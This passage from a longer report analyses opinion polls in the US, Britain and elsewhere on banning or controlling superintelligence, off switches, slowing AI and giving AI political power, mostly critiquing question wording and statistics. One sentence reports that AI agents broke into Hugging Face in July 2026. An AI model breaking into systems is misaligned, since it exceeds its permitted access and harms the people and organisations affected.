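| Bryson Gillette, Sept. 2026 | companies building it | 58 opposed | — | — |

### Who makes up the majority

The 64 percent in the 2025 survey is made up of the 30 percent who would never allow superhuman AI and the roughly 34 percent who would allow it once developers had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Another 16 percent accepted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16 percent took a position that Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 5 percent wanted companies to go as quickly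 as possible.

Most adults therefore oppose building superhuman AI now, but only 30 percent oppose ever building it. Half (34 + 16 percent) would accept it on some terms.

The 63 percent who supported a ban in the AIMS survey were probably divided in the same way. Anthis and colleagues asked whether respondents agreed with the statement "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans," which has no end date or condition. The statement got more than twice the support that "never" got in 2025. Respondents who wanted a condition could not choose one, and many of them must have found a ban closer to their view than no ban. If opinion in 2023 was like opinion in 2025, about half of the ban's supporters (33 of the 63 percentage points) would have chosen a conditional option had there been one.

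In a September 2023 YouGov poll for AIPI, 63 percent of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, Vox reported. PC Gamer covered the poll under a headline about the 63 percent who wanted a law to stop anyone from ever creating superintelligence, and called the public "unanimous," although more than a third of the voters had not given that answer. Nor does the answer imply support for a permanent ban, since a voter who wanted Congress to block superintelligence only until somebody knew how to control it could also have said yes.

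Even the best-known call for a ban, a statement signed in October 2025 by Prince Harry, Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and others, asks for a prohibition only until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in." The subheading of Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* cites the 30 percent who would never allow superhuman AI, but those people want something stricter than the signatories asked for. The Sanders/Casar bill also goes further than the statement and would ban superintelligence permanently.

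### When the question includes a condition

In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), 82 percent of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Agreement was 84 percent among Democrats, 83 percent among Republicans and 79 percent among independents.

Almost anyone can agree with that statement. People who would never allow superintelligence can agree because it would forbid companies from building superintelligence today. Optimists can agree because they expect companies to solve the control problem soon, so they give up very little. The 82 percent is best understood as the share who reject building smarter-than-human AI without control, which is a much weaker demand than a ban. In the same poll, only 21 percent preferred a conditional ban on more powerful AI to mandatory safeguards.

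In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) polled people on a stricter principle, that superintelligence "should be prohibited" until two conditions are met, and 69 percent agreed. FLI's method was nearly the same as AIPI's, so the 13-point difference in agreement probably comes mostly from the wording. Disagreement was almost identical in the two polls, at 9 and 8 percent, but 24 percent were not sure in FLI's poll, compared with 10 percent in AIPI's.

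AIPI's statement was about how companies ought to behave, while FLI's called for a prohibition. One of FLI's conditions, strong public support, is unrelated to whether the technology is safe. Some people who favor caution seem to hesitate over a prohibition, but few of them oppose it.

Forty-five percent of the same respondents strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence, compared with 69 percent who strongly agreed with the principle of being able to shut AI down.

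Neither poll specified who would decide whether the condition had been met. Under AIPI's wording, a company could announce that it had demonstrated control of its own system, with no outside check required. A broad scientific consensus could take decades or never come. People who agreed with both statements may have had in mind anything from a few months of testing to a ban lasting beyond their lifetimes.

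At the end of September 2026, 58 percent of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligence, according to Mousicos. This is the most recent figure and the lowest. The question didn't specify whether "building" meant with or without safeguards, so voters who would accept superintelligence once it was controllable had to guess. Because the question was about companies, people who would trust a government laboratory to build superintelligence could also have said they were opposed.

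The two polls asked different questions of different populations, so the drop from 64 to 58 percent does not show that opposition weakened during a year of AI security incidents. The margin of error for the gap is also about 4 points, even before any allowance for weighting.

### What the polls called superintelligence

Respondents in these polls were picturing different machines, because some read a detailed account of superintelligence and others read only the word:

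- AIMS 2023: AI "smarter than humans," with a general definition of robots and AIs that included computer programs and "virtual copies of human brains"
- AIPI 2023: superintelligence, which Vox explained to its readers as a system smarter than humans
- FLI 2025: systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks," followed by a list of six abilities
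- FLI February 2026: superintelligence, with no definition
- AIPI June 2026: AI systems smarter than humans, with no definition
- Bryson Gillette 2026: AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion

"Smarter than humans" can mean smarter than an average person or than the best expert, and at one task or at all of them. Chess programs already beat every human at chess. Respondents who took the phrase loosely might have thought AIPI's statement covered products already on sale, while those who took it strictly were judging a machine that doesn't exist. Stricter definitions did not produce more opposition, since the 2025 survey had the strictest and its 64 percent is almost the same as the two figures from 2023.

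In the 2025 survey, 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five years, and 67 percent thought somebody would eventually build it. Since 64 percent opposed building it under current conditions, at least 31 percent of adults (64 + 67 − 100) must both expect it and oppose building it.

### The long descriptions in FLI's 2025 survey

FLI's respondents read descriptions of expert-level AI and then of superhuman AI before giving their views. The text on superhuman AI listed six abilities, including making scientific discoveries beyond human reach, inventing technologies, improving its own design and running global shipping better than people can. It named two companies that intend to build such systems. It ended by describing a controversy in which proponents argue for enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Respondents also rated six benefits as reasons to develop superhuman AI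 and six risks as reasons not to.

Most people have thought little about superintelligence, and without a description many would have based their answers on films. People also find it harder to answer when the word is undefined. In FLI's February 2026 poll, which gave no definition, 24 percent were not sure about prohibiting superintelligence. In the 2025 survey only about 4 percent fell outside the three groups, although some people who were unsure had chosen the ambiguous answers. The survey also asked about six benefits, and a majority called each one a good reason to develop superhuman AI, from 53 percent for expanding human capabilities and consciousness to 67 percent for solving major scientific challenges.

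But a text with equal numbers of benefits and risks can still lean one way. One of the six abilities was strategic planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations," with a military campaign as an example. The text also included no opposing view on the claim that superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. A respondent who reads that claim has good reason to want everything stopped early, since there might be no time to react later.

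The benefits listed for superhuman AI were also less appealing than they could have been. While 83 percent of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, only 58 percent said the same of the closest benefit listed for superhuman AI, ending "disease, aging, and death." Some of that drop may reflect fear of the more powerful system, but many people who want cures don't want to live forever. An advocate for superhuman AI would probably have listed cures by themselves.

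The description probably added little to the 64 percent total, because shorter questions in other polls found 58 to 63 percent against. The split within that total is less certain. No other poll in the table separated "never" from "only once controllable," so the 30 percent figure is unconfirmed, and the warning about speed might have moved some people from one answer to the other. Respondents answered differently about expert-level AI, which only 17 percent would never allow and 40 percent would hold back until it was safe and controllable.

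### Knowledge and opposition

High scorers on Bryson Gillette's quiz were more opposed to superhuman AI than low scorers. The benefits and risks columns below are averages of six items each, calculated from the firm's published figures. All figures are percentages.

| Score | Share of adults | Called the benefits good reasons to develop it | Called the risks good reasons not to | Never, or only once safe | Accepted development |
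|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24 | 62 | 75 | 72 | 13 |
| Moderate | 61 | 61 | 64 | 64 | 15 |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 50 | 49 | 23 |

High scorers differed from low scorers mainly in giving more weight to the risks. The largest gap was on human extinction, which 79 percent of high scorers and 48 percent of low scorers called a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. High scorers also valued the benefits slightly more than low scorers did, so they were not simply hostile to the technology. Low scorers found the benefits a little more persuasive than the risks.

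The result is the opposite when people rate their own knowledge. Support for unrestricted development of advanced AI was 46 percent among adults who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI, 52 percent among people who work in AI and machine learning, and 39 percent among daily users. Of the people opposed to superhuman AI under current conditions, 55 percent said they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding.

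These findings are compatible, because the quiz and the self-rating measure different things. Most high scorers described their knowledge as basic or working, and used AI about as often as everyone else. Some people who call themselves experts may be enthusiasts who use AI a lot and like it. Others may tend to say yes in surveys, both to being an expert and to unrestricted development. The firm noted that people who claim experience with AI tend to have views similar to those of low scorers.

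AI professionals' support for unrestricted development could reflect knowledge of the technology that the quiz didn't cover, or the fact that they earn their living from AI. The survey cannot separate the two explanations, and with 2,000 respondents it probably included few people who work in AI.

People opposed to superhuman AI under current conditions were also more likely to be women (55 percent) and more likely to be 55 or over (45 percent). Age may therefore explain part of the high scorers' opposition.

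### Perceived risk, trust and AI minds

The most detailed analysis of why people favor a ban comes from Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, who reanalyzed the 1,099 responses to the 2023 AIMS supplement. They averaged each person's answers to three statements, each on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

- a ban on developing general AI smarter than humans (average answer 4.66)
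- a global ban on data centers large enough to train such AI (4.64)
- a global ban on developing sentience in AI, meaning the ability to feel (4.82)

The averages are less than a point above the scale's midpoint of 4, so support for a ban in 2023 was widespread but not very strong.

Bullock and colleagues then estimated how well other answers predicted support for a ban. They fitted one equation for bans and one for slowing AI development together, because factors not covered by the predictors tend to affect support for both in the same direction. Demographic traits and familiarity with AI explained 6 percent of the variation in support for bans. Adding trust in governments, AI companies and AI technology raised this to 20 percent, and then adding perceived risk raised it to 46 percent.

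Perceived risk was the average of respondents' ratings of four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. With the other predictors held constant, a person one standard deviation higher on perceived risk was 0.59 standard deviations higher on support for bans. Both standard deviations are about 1.6 points, so a respondent who scored 1.6 points higher on perceived risk scored about 1 point higher on support for bans. The simple correlation between the two is 0.64, so perceived risk alone accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in support (0.64²). The other predictors add about 5 percentage points.

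| Predictor | Before adding perceived risk | After adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | — | +0.59 |

Trust in companies no longer predicted views on a ban once the model included perceived risk, so people who trust the companies may oppose a ban mainly because they see less danger. By contrast, people who thought governments able to regulate AI were more willing to have them ban it. This could be a problem for supporters of a federal ban, since Pew found that most adults lack confidence in the government on AI.

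Trust may also explain why heavy users are more permissive. In the AIMS data, people with more exposure to AI trusted it more (a correlation of 0.49), but exposure had no significant link with support for bans after controlling for demographics, and a weak positive link after also controlling for trust. Education made no difference, and older people and women supported bans slightly more, as in FLI's survey.

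The link between risk and bans is partly built into the questions, since almost anyone who agrees that AI is likely to cause human extinction would want some of it banned. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, could also inflate the link by raising scores on both measures. It can't be the main cause, though, because people who agreed with statements about trusting AI technology were less likely to support a ban. The model also doesn't show what causes what. People who already favor a ban may rate the risks higher to match, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not test causes with a single survey.

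Although its title mentions "digital minds", the study did not test whether people who see minds in AI are more likely to want bans. The term refers to AI systems such as ChatGPT, and none of the predictors measured whether respondents thought that AI could think or feel. The closest evidence is a comparison by Anthis and colleagues of survey answers from 2021 and 2023. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of AI's ability to think analytically rose from 62.7 to 67.1, and the rating for having feelings rose from 33.7 to 36.5. Opposition to building digital minds grew over the same period. But different people answered in each year, and the release of ChatGPT in between could have caused both changes without either affecting the other.

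In 2023, 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI. The researchers were partly inspired by Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who proposed a moratorium on artificial consciousness. People might favor such a ban to keep AI from suffering, even if they don't expect it to harm anyone, and the risk questions don't measure this motive.

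## Opinion on AI control outside the United States

Britain is the easiest country to compare with the United States. The government, a campaign group, and a polling firm that tends to find less demand for caution have all asked the public there about the control of advanced AI.

### British polls on slowing AI and forbidding superintelligence

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, had YouGov poll British voters on October 18 and 19, 2023, two weeks before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) gives these results:

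- 78 percent supported a global watchdog to regulate AI, and 8 percent opposed it
- 74 percent agreed that public policy should aim to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities
- 60 percent thought policy should prevent AI from acquiring those abilities at all, and 60 percent supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI
- 57 percent supported slowing the increase in AI's capabilities, and 24 percent opposed it

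At least 14 percent of voters (74 − 60) wanted to prevent superhuman AI from arriving rapidly but did not say that policy should prevent it altogether. *Taking control*, a later policy paper from ControlAI (Miotti, 2025), omits "rapidly" and cites the 74 percent as support for preventing AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities." The same sentence mixes British and American results without distinguishing them. One of the American results is the 82 percent of voters who, according to AI Impacts, chose going "slowly and deliberately."

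In January 2025 YouGov asked 2,344 UK adults about prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, and again 60 percent were in favor, according to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025). More, 75 percent, would prohibit AI that could break out of its environment. Perrigo (2025) covered the subject for TIME in *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI*. The 60 percent is close to the American figures for the same two years, 63 and 64 percent. But ControlAI's summaries paraphrase the questions and don't include the choice between "never" and "only once controllable", which split the American majority roughly in half.

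A poll of UK adults by the firm Public First found less one-sided opinion. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) reports the poll and has a foreword from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants wide adoption of AI. The figures below are percentages.

| Subject | ControlAI | Dupont and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An international body | 78 for a global watchdog to regulate AI, 8 against | 68 for an intergovernmental organization to monitor AI safety |
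| Slowing AI | 57 for, 24 against | 40 slower, 35 same pace, 10 faster |
| AI smarter than humans | 60 for a treaty banning it | 51 call trying to create it a bad idea, 21 a good idea |

Part of the 10-point gap on an international body comes from the answer options. Public First let people say that a policy might become necessary later, and the 68 percent includes only those who wanted the organization now. American polls show a similar gap on slowing AI. When Public First offered Americans the same three speeds in 2023, only 33 percent chose slower. British adults were 7 points more likely to want a slowdown, but they answered a year later and after questions about superintelligence, which may have made them more cautious.

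Public First also asked about banning new research into AI. Seventeen percent wanted a ban now and 40 percent called it a bad idea. About half were open to a ban at some point, so roughly a third would consider one only later. The ban was the only policy on the firm's list that more people called a bad idea than wanted now. It is much broader than the pauses in American polls, which mostly applied to advanced AI, so the 17 percent doesn't show that the British are less willing than Americans to pause advanced AI.

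### Rivalry with China

Public First asked people to choose between keeping Britain at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that meant a slower pace and "letting other countries like China take the lead." Responsible development was chosen by 43 percent and staying at the frontier by 39 percent, while 18 percent didn't know. In Fox News's poll of American voters, 8 in 10 chose careful development over rapid advancement.

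The British question explicitly stated the downside of caution and Fox's did not, so the wording probably explains some of the difference between the countries.

A later poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the social effects of AI, found much more support for caution. In late 2025, 89 percent of 1,928 UK adults agreed that companies should hold AI products back until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down" (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). Only 38 percent agreed that it was important to keep up with other countries on AI, even if that meant lighter rules.

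People's tendency to agree with any survey statement can't explain the 51-point difference in agreement between these two statements. But at least 27 percent agreed with both (89 + 38 − 100), though it is hard to have lighter rules while holding every product back until somebody has proved it safe. The first statement is about releasing products, so a company could accept it and still develop more powerful models at full speed.

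### The pace of AI

British and American answers agree most closely on whether AI is developing too fast. *UK Compass*, a report for policy advocates by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, uses a YouGov survey from December 2025 in which 65 percent of British respondents thought AI was developing too fast and 2 percent too slowly. Pew's American figures two months later were 63 and 2 percent.

The British survey oversampled Black people, Asian people and residents of marginal constituencies, then weighted them down to their share of the population. Its margin of error was ±2.7 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 1,300 people, although its effective base was 2,774. The gap between the countries is well within what chance could produce.

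The British also resemble Americans in wanting their government to act on AI while doubting its ability to do so. In the same survey, 85 percent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10 percent preferred voluntary industry guidelines, but 80 percent distrusted the government's ability to control AI.

Other British polls show that the wording of a question matters a good deal. *UK Compass* nevertheless presents its 85 percent as the latest figure in a trend that has risen for years, from 62 to 72 to 89 percent, and concludes that wording has nothing to do with it. Only the first rise, from 62 to 72 percent, comes from repeating a question, which asked whether laws and regulations would make people more comfortable with AI. The 89 percent is the share who wanted products held back until proved safe.

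### A campaign's question and an official one

The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked about the oversight of powerful AI in the same month as ControlAI. Deltapoll interviewed people online in nine countries for the centre from October 9 to 13, 2023. The centre's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports that 76 percent of the 1,090 British respondents agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, and 62 percent would support a government-backed institute that did so.

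Support for ControlAI's proposed global watchdog was 78 percent, 16 points higher than for the government's institute. A weaker proposal would normally attract more support, and an institute that runs tests would be far less powerful than a body that regulates AI worldwide. The word "government" may explain some of the gap, since the official survey's figure was 14 points lower for a government-backed institute than for independent experts. ControlAI also described its respondents as voters, while Deltapoll interviewed adults in general. In ControlAI's poll, 85 percent of people who had voted to remain in the European Union and 81 percent of those who had voted to leave supported the watchdog. Both figures are above the overall 78 percent, so people who had voted for neither side must have been less supportive.

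Polls from campaign groups don't always show higher support than other polls. The campaign group ControlAI reported that in January 2025, 82 percent supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute's late-2025 poll also found 82 percent support for mandatory safety testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute isn't neutral either, since Parker uses its poll to argue that the government should pass binding rules.

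### Stopping harmful AI and keeping decisions with people

The closest British counterpart to the American off-switch question is in *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Eighty-eight percent of UK residents said it was important that public authorities, and not only companies, can stop the use of an AI product that could seriously harm the public. A year later, Parker reported a figure of 89 percent for a similar power.

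These figures are almost the same as the 86 percent of likely American voters who wanted a guaranteed off switch, but the British power is more like a product recall. A regulator could order a company to withdraw a chatbot, and the company would need some way to comply. The British question also specified who would hold the power and when they could use it, while the American question did not.

The British evidence also comes from a better sample. NatCen, a research organization, drew its 3,513 respondents from a panel that it recruits at random, and 62 percent of the panel members it invited took part. Like AP-NORC's 29.7 percent, that rate leaves out people who declined to join the panel.

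Miotti's paper proposes a "kill switch" that is closer to the American one. Regulators could use it to halt AI development or withdraw access to a model after monitoring had detected a danger and an alarm had reached the right officials. They would hold regular drills to see how long a shutdown took. None of the poll figures he cites is about this proposal.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 63 percent of the public were not comfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. Thirty-seven percent thought humans should always make such decisions and be able to explain them, and only 8 percent thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. A larger share of Americans in the Rutgers survey, between 45 and 54 percent, wanted no AI at all, but those questions were about specific decisions such as parole and hiring.

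A right to deal with a human also has some support. Sixty-five percent would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions. NatCen describes this as appealing to a human, but the institute's report mentions only procedures for appeal, which could include review by a second program. People also worry about depending on AI. Sixty-six percent were concerned that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT reduce problem-solving and critical thinking. That is close to the 62 percent of Americans who saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions.

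### Countries where people are more optimistic

Deltapoll's survey for the British government polled 1,090 to 1,164 adults in each of nine countries: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Majorities in all nine agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, from 59 percent in Japan to 76 percent in the UK and Singapore. In nearly all the countries, more than half were worried about humans losing control of AI.

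Optimism about AI and support for safeguards went together in some countries. The largest group in Italy, Singapore and South Korea thought AI had more benefits than risks, while the largest group in the other six countries thought the opposite. Singapore tied for the most support for testing, and Italy had the most support for a government-backed safety institute, at 65 percent. South Korea had the highest agreement, 56 percent, that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Germany, where the largest group saw more risks than benefits, had the lowest, at 40 percent.

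In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. The results from Singapore and South Korea show that this optimism doesn't necessarily mean they would reject an off switch or a slowdown. People who expect a lot from AI may want it tested because they plan to rely on it.

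The government survey's key findings cover testing and the fear of losing control, but not shutdown, the speed of development, a pause or a ban on superintelligence. British polls cover the speed of development, slowing it down, and superintelligence. The figures on a pause with a stated end and on a guaranteed off switch are American. The nearest British questions are about a ban on all new research and the withdrawal of harmful products.

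### Why countries are hard to compare

The choice of answer options can change results within one country by as much as results differ between countries. In June 2026, Deltapoll found that 52 percent of UK adults thought AI had more risks than benefits and 34 percent thought it had more benefits than risks, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). In the same month, the ONS, Britain's official statistics office, also offered the answer that risks and benefits were equal. Forty-three percent chose it, while 38 percent saw more risks and 13 percent more benefits. Comparing a foreign survey that has a middle option with a British one that doesn't could therefore make a difference in format look like a national difference.

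In Australia, 69 percent chose strict rules for AI over minimal ones when the pollster removed a "balanced" option, according to Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026).

People in different countries also use answer scales differently. Some are more likely to agree with a statement, and others prefer the middle of the scale, as researchers have often found in Japan. Japan had the lowest support for testing in the nine-country survey, but its respondents may have been avoiding strong answers. Comparing opponents as well as supporters helps in interpreting such differences. On extinction, 40 percent of Germans agreed and no country had more than 13 percent who disagreed, so at least 47 percent of Germans took neither side. The gap between Germany and South Korea comes largely from people without a firm view.

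Translation adds another problem. "Control" can mean supervising a system, being in charge of it or restraining it, and a translator may have to choose one. Even a careful translation of "superintelligence" may sound more technical, or more like science fiction, than the English word.

Online panels miss people who are poor, live in the countryside or rarely use the internet. This matters less in the nine rich countries Deltapoll surveyed than it would in India, where an online sample would leave out a large part of the population. The Ada Lovelace Institute survey included extra people with low incomes or few digital skills, and these groups were 5 or 6 points more likely than the whole sample to be uncomfortable with AI making decisions about their lives. An online poll that missed them would make the British look slightly more comfortable with AI than they are. In other countries, the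 error could be larger or be in the opposite direction.

Dreksler and colleagues drew their findings mostly from North America and Europe and warn against applying them elsewhere. They describe the Global South as "starkly underrepresented" in surveys about AI. Respondents in China may also hesitate to tell a pollster that the state should halt an industry it promotes.

All of these British, Australian and multi-country surveys also took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while the latest American polls came afterwards. In the most recent British comparison over time, King's College London reported that the share of UK adults who saw more risks than benefits rose from 48 percent in October 2023 to 52 percent in June 2026, a month before the break-in. If the earlier sample was the government survey's 1,090 people, this small rise is barely larger than chance could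 produce.

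## Letting AI take the place of politicians

The first well-known survey on AI in place of politicians also comes from Europe, and it predates ChatGPT by almost four years. Headlines tend to present every such survey as a sign that people want machines to govern them, but pollsters have asked about four different things:

- national decisions: AI makes important decisions about how to run the country
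- seats: an AI system holds some of the seats in parliament, next to human members
- comparison: respondents judge whether AI would do better than elected representatives, and nobody proposes to replace anyone
- legal authority: the law gives an AI system power over most public policy

Someone can believe that AI would make better decisions than their representative and still want to elect a representative. Giving AI seats in parliament also gives it much less power than giving it legal authority, since an AI system with 20 of 400 seats could lose every vote.

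### IE University's surveys of 2019 and 2021

In January 2019, the Center for the Governance of Change at Spain's IE University polled about 2,500 adults. Its *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported that a quarter would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. The share was about one in three in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. If the country samples were about equal in size, the share in the other countries, including Spain, Italy and France, must have averaged about 20 percent.

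The release paraphrases the question, so it is hard to tell how much power AI would have had. In *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, Bischof wrote in one place that AI would make the decisions and in another that it would guide them. A minister who follows an AI forecast is guided by AI but still makes the decision.

In the same survey, 70 percent wanted politicians to take strong measures to curb automation, even if that slowed technological progress. IE's researchers called it a paradox that people are disillusioned with governments and yet ask them to act. But the 25 percent who preferred AI to politicians and the 70 percent who wanted politicians to curb automation could be different people, since the two shares add up to less than 100 percent.

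Two years later, IE University asked 2,769 adults in 11 countries about a more specific proposal (*European Tech Insights 2021*, 2021). It involved "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving the vacated seats to an AI algorithm with access to respondents' data "to maximise your interests." Respondents could be strongly or somewhat in favor or against, and had no "don't know" option. They came from panels that the firm Netquest and its affiliates recruit through social media, mailings and referrals, so the sample was closer to an opt-in panel than to a probability panel.

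The table also shows answers to a second survey question, whether people would rather have AI or a human decide on their welfare payments. The figures are percentages.

| Country | For AI seats | Against AI seats | Prefer AI to decide on welfare payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 34 | 41 |
| Italy | 59 | 41 | 37 |
| Estonia | 56 | 44 | 37 |
| Poland | 55 | 45 | 31 |
| France | 52 | 48 | 24 |
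| Sweden | 47 | 53 | 32 |
| Germany | 46 | 54 | 24 |
| Netherlands | 44 | 56 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 69 | 22 |
| European average | 51 | 49 | 30 |
| China | 75 | 25 | about 50 |
| United States | 40 | 60 | 30 |

The European figure is a simple average of the nine European countries (456 ÷ 9 = 50.7), so Estonia counts as much as Germany. Weighting by population would bring it to about 50 percent. If IE divided its sample evenly, each country had about 250 respondents and a margin of error of about ±6 points, and the nine together had a margin of about ±2 points. The survey therefore shows Europeans about evenly split. Support was clearly above half in Spain and Italy and clearly below half in the United Kingdom, but the samples were too small to show whether it was above or below half in the other six.

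More than 60 percent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 and 56 percent of those aged 35 to 44 were in favor, while most people over 55 were against. IE University concluded that younger generations are more open to the idea, but support among those aged 18 to 24 seems to have been only about 47 percent, the same as among people over 64.

The university's press release, titled *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, overstated the survey's result. The question didn't mention robots, and the proposal it described would have kept an unstated number of human members.

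### What else the 2021 question measured

Respondents who only wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes to IE's question. So did anyone attracted by the promise to maximize their interests, which human politicians can't credibly promise every voter. IE could have separated these motives by asking half the sample about cutting the same number of seats without giving them to an AI.

Other answers in the survey suggest that such motives added a good deal to support for AI seats. Thirty percent of Europeans preferred AI to a civil servant for decisions on their welfare payments, and only 8 percent preferred a robot to a human for a medical test. People probably do not trust AI more with a nation's laws than with a welfare claim, yet support for AI seats was higher than support for AI welfare decisions in every European country surveyed. The gap ranged from 9 points in the United Kingdom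 to 28 points in France.

Comparing the 2019 and 2021 surveys suggests the same. The Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom were the most supportive of AI in 2019 and the least supportive in 2021. British support hardly moved, from about a third to 31 percent. Support in the remaining countries averaged about 20 percent in 2019, but in Spain, Italy and France it was far higher than that in 2021. Opinion could have changed during the pandemic, but a mention of fewer parliamentarians would also appeal more in some countries than in others. Italians, for example, had voted in a referendum to shrink their parliament four months before IE's survey.

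The countries most willing to let AI decide on welfare payments were still generally the ones most in favor of AI seats (the correlation across the nine European countries is 0.83). Attitudes to AI may therefore explain much of the difference between countries, while the other parts of the proposal may have raised support everywhere. One part may have lowered support, since some people would have objected to an algorithm having access to their data.

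The lack of a "don't know" option also affected the result. When IE asked about a tax on technology companies, 20 percent of Europeans chose "I don't know." If the same share were undecided about AI seats and split evenly when forced to choose, about 41 percent were in favor and 39 percent against.

### Comparing AI with elected representatives

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI for developers and governments, has repeatedly asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. Each of its Global Dialogues brings together about 1,000 people from dozens of countries online to answer questions and react to one another's answers. CIP's funders include the Future of Life Institute and Google.org, and it counts Anthropic and OpenAI among its partners.

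Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reported that 38 percent agreed in the fourth round, in spring 2025. Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), has given the figure as 37 percent. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reported slightly more agreement in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. In Round 9, which had 1,103 participants from 69 countries, CIP found 36.6 percent agreement, so the increase does not seem to have lasted.

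The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has also published a larger figure, 58 percent, but has reported it in two ways. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes it as the share who trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, while its *Democracy and AI* (2025) describes it as the share who agreed that AI could make better decisions than *local* elected representatives.

The most likely source is a pair of fourth-round questions about trust. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that 58 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 percent trusted elected officials to do so. At least 30 percent (58 − 28) must therefore trust their chatbot but not elected officials. The share who trust chatbots *more* could be higher or lower than 58 percent, because someone can trust both and still trust one more.

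People can trust a chatbot without being confident in its political decisions. In the same round, 58 percent trusted their chatbot and 38 percent agreed that AI could decide better than government representatives, so at least 20 percent trusted their chatbot without agreeing. A person may rely on a chatbot for a recipe or advice about a difficult boss, where it has no reason to favor anyone else, but passing a budget means choosing whose interests come first.

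CIP recruits through Prolific, an online service that supplies survey participants, and 67 percent of Round 9 participants were under 35. The project describes its sample as mostly urban and digitally engaged, and warns against treating the dialogue as a nationally representative poll. Young, urban, digitally engaged people are probably more comfortable with AI than others in their countries, so the 37 percent figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

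About 16 months after Keir Starmer became prime minister, Merlin Strategy polled 2,000 UK adults for The Spectator, a conservative magazine, on whether he or AI would do a better job of running the country. In *Half of voters prefer AI to Keir Starmer*, Steerpike reported that 51 percent chose Starmer and 49 percent chose AI. These figures add up to 100, so undecided people either had to choose or were left out.

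The groups that chose AI were those most likely to dislike Starmer. Seventy percent of supporters of Reform, a right-wing opposition party, preferred AI, as did 63 percent of people who voted to leave the European Union and 57 percent of people aged 65 and over. Older people are usually the most wary of AI in government, so their answers probably reflect their opinion of the prime minister. Steerpike's claim that half the public favors "switching" to AI does not follow from a question about who would do a better job.

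### Giving AI authority over policy

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a telephone and online survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, with a margin of error of ±3 points. The Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank, sponsored the survey in the fall of 2025.

In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), 41 percent of respondents supported a proposal that, if AI continued to improve, would "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions. Forty-nine percent opposed it and 10 percent were not sure. Thirty-four percent strongly opposed it, while 20 percent strongly supported it. Before answering, respondents read that some people suggest a more influential role for AI and that many Americans are unhappy with officials, agencies and politicians.

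The introduction gave respondents only a reason to say yes. They read nothing about who would build the system, or how anyone could overrule it or vote it out. They also had to assume that AI would keep improving, and each person could imagine as much improvement as they liked.

In two more Heartland questions with the same format, 36 percent supported revising the Constitution so that AI could determine people's rights, including speech and religion, and 35 percent supported giving AI control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war. These ideas are far more drastic than letting AI set tax policy, but support was only 5 or 6 points lower. Either about a third of young voters would give AI control of nearly anything, or many respondents agreed without thinking much about the proposals.

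Rasmussen Reports' breakdown by group gives some reason to suspect the second. The percentages are total support for giving AI control of most policy decisions.

| Group | Support |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 48 |
| Aged 25–29 | 53 |
| Aged 30–34 | 36 |
| Aged 35–39 | 27 |
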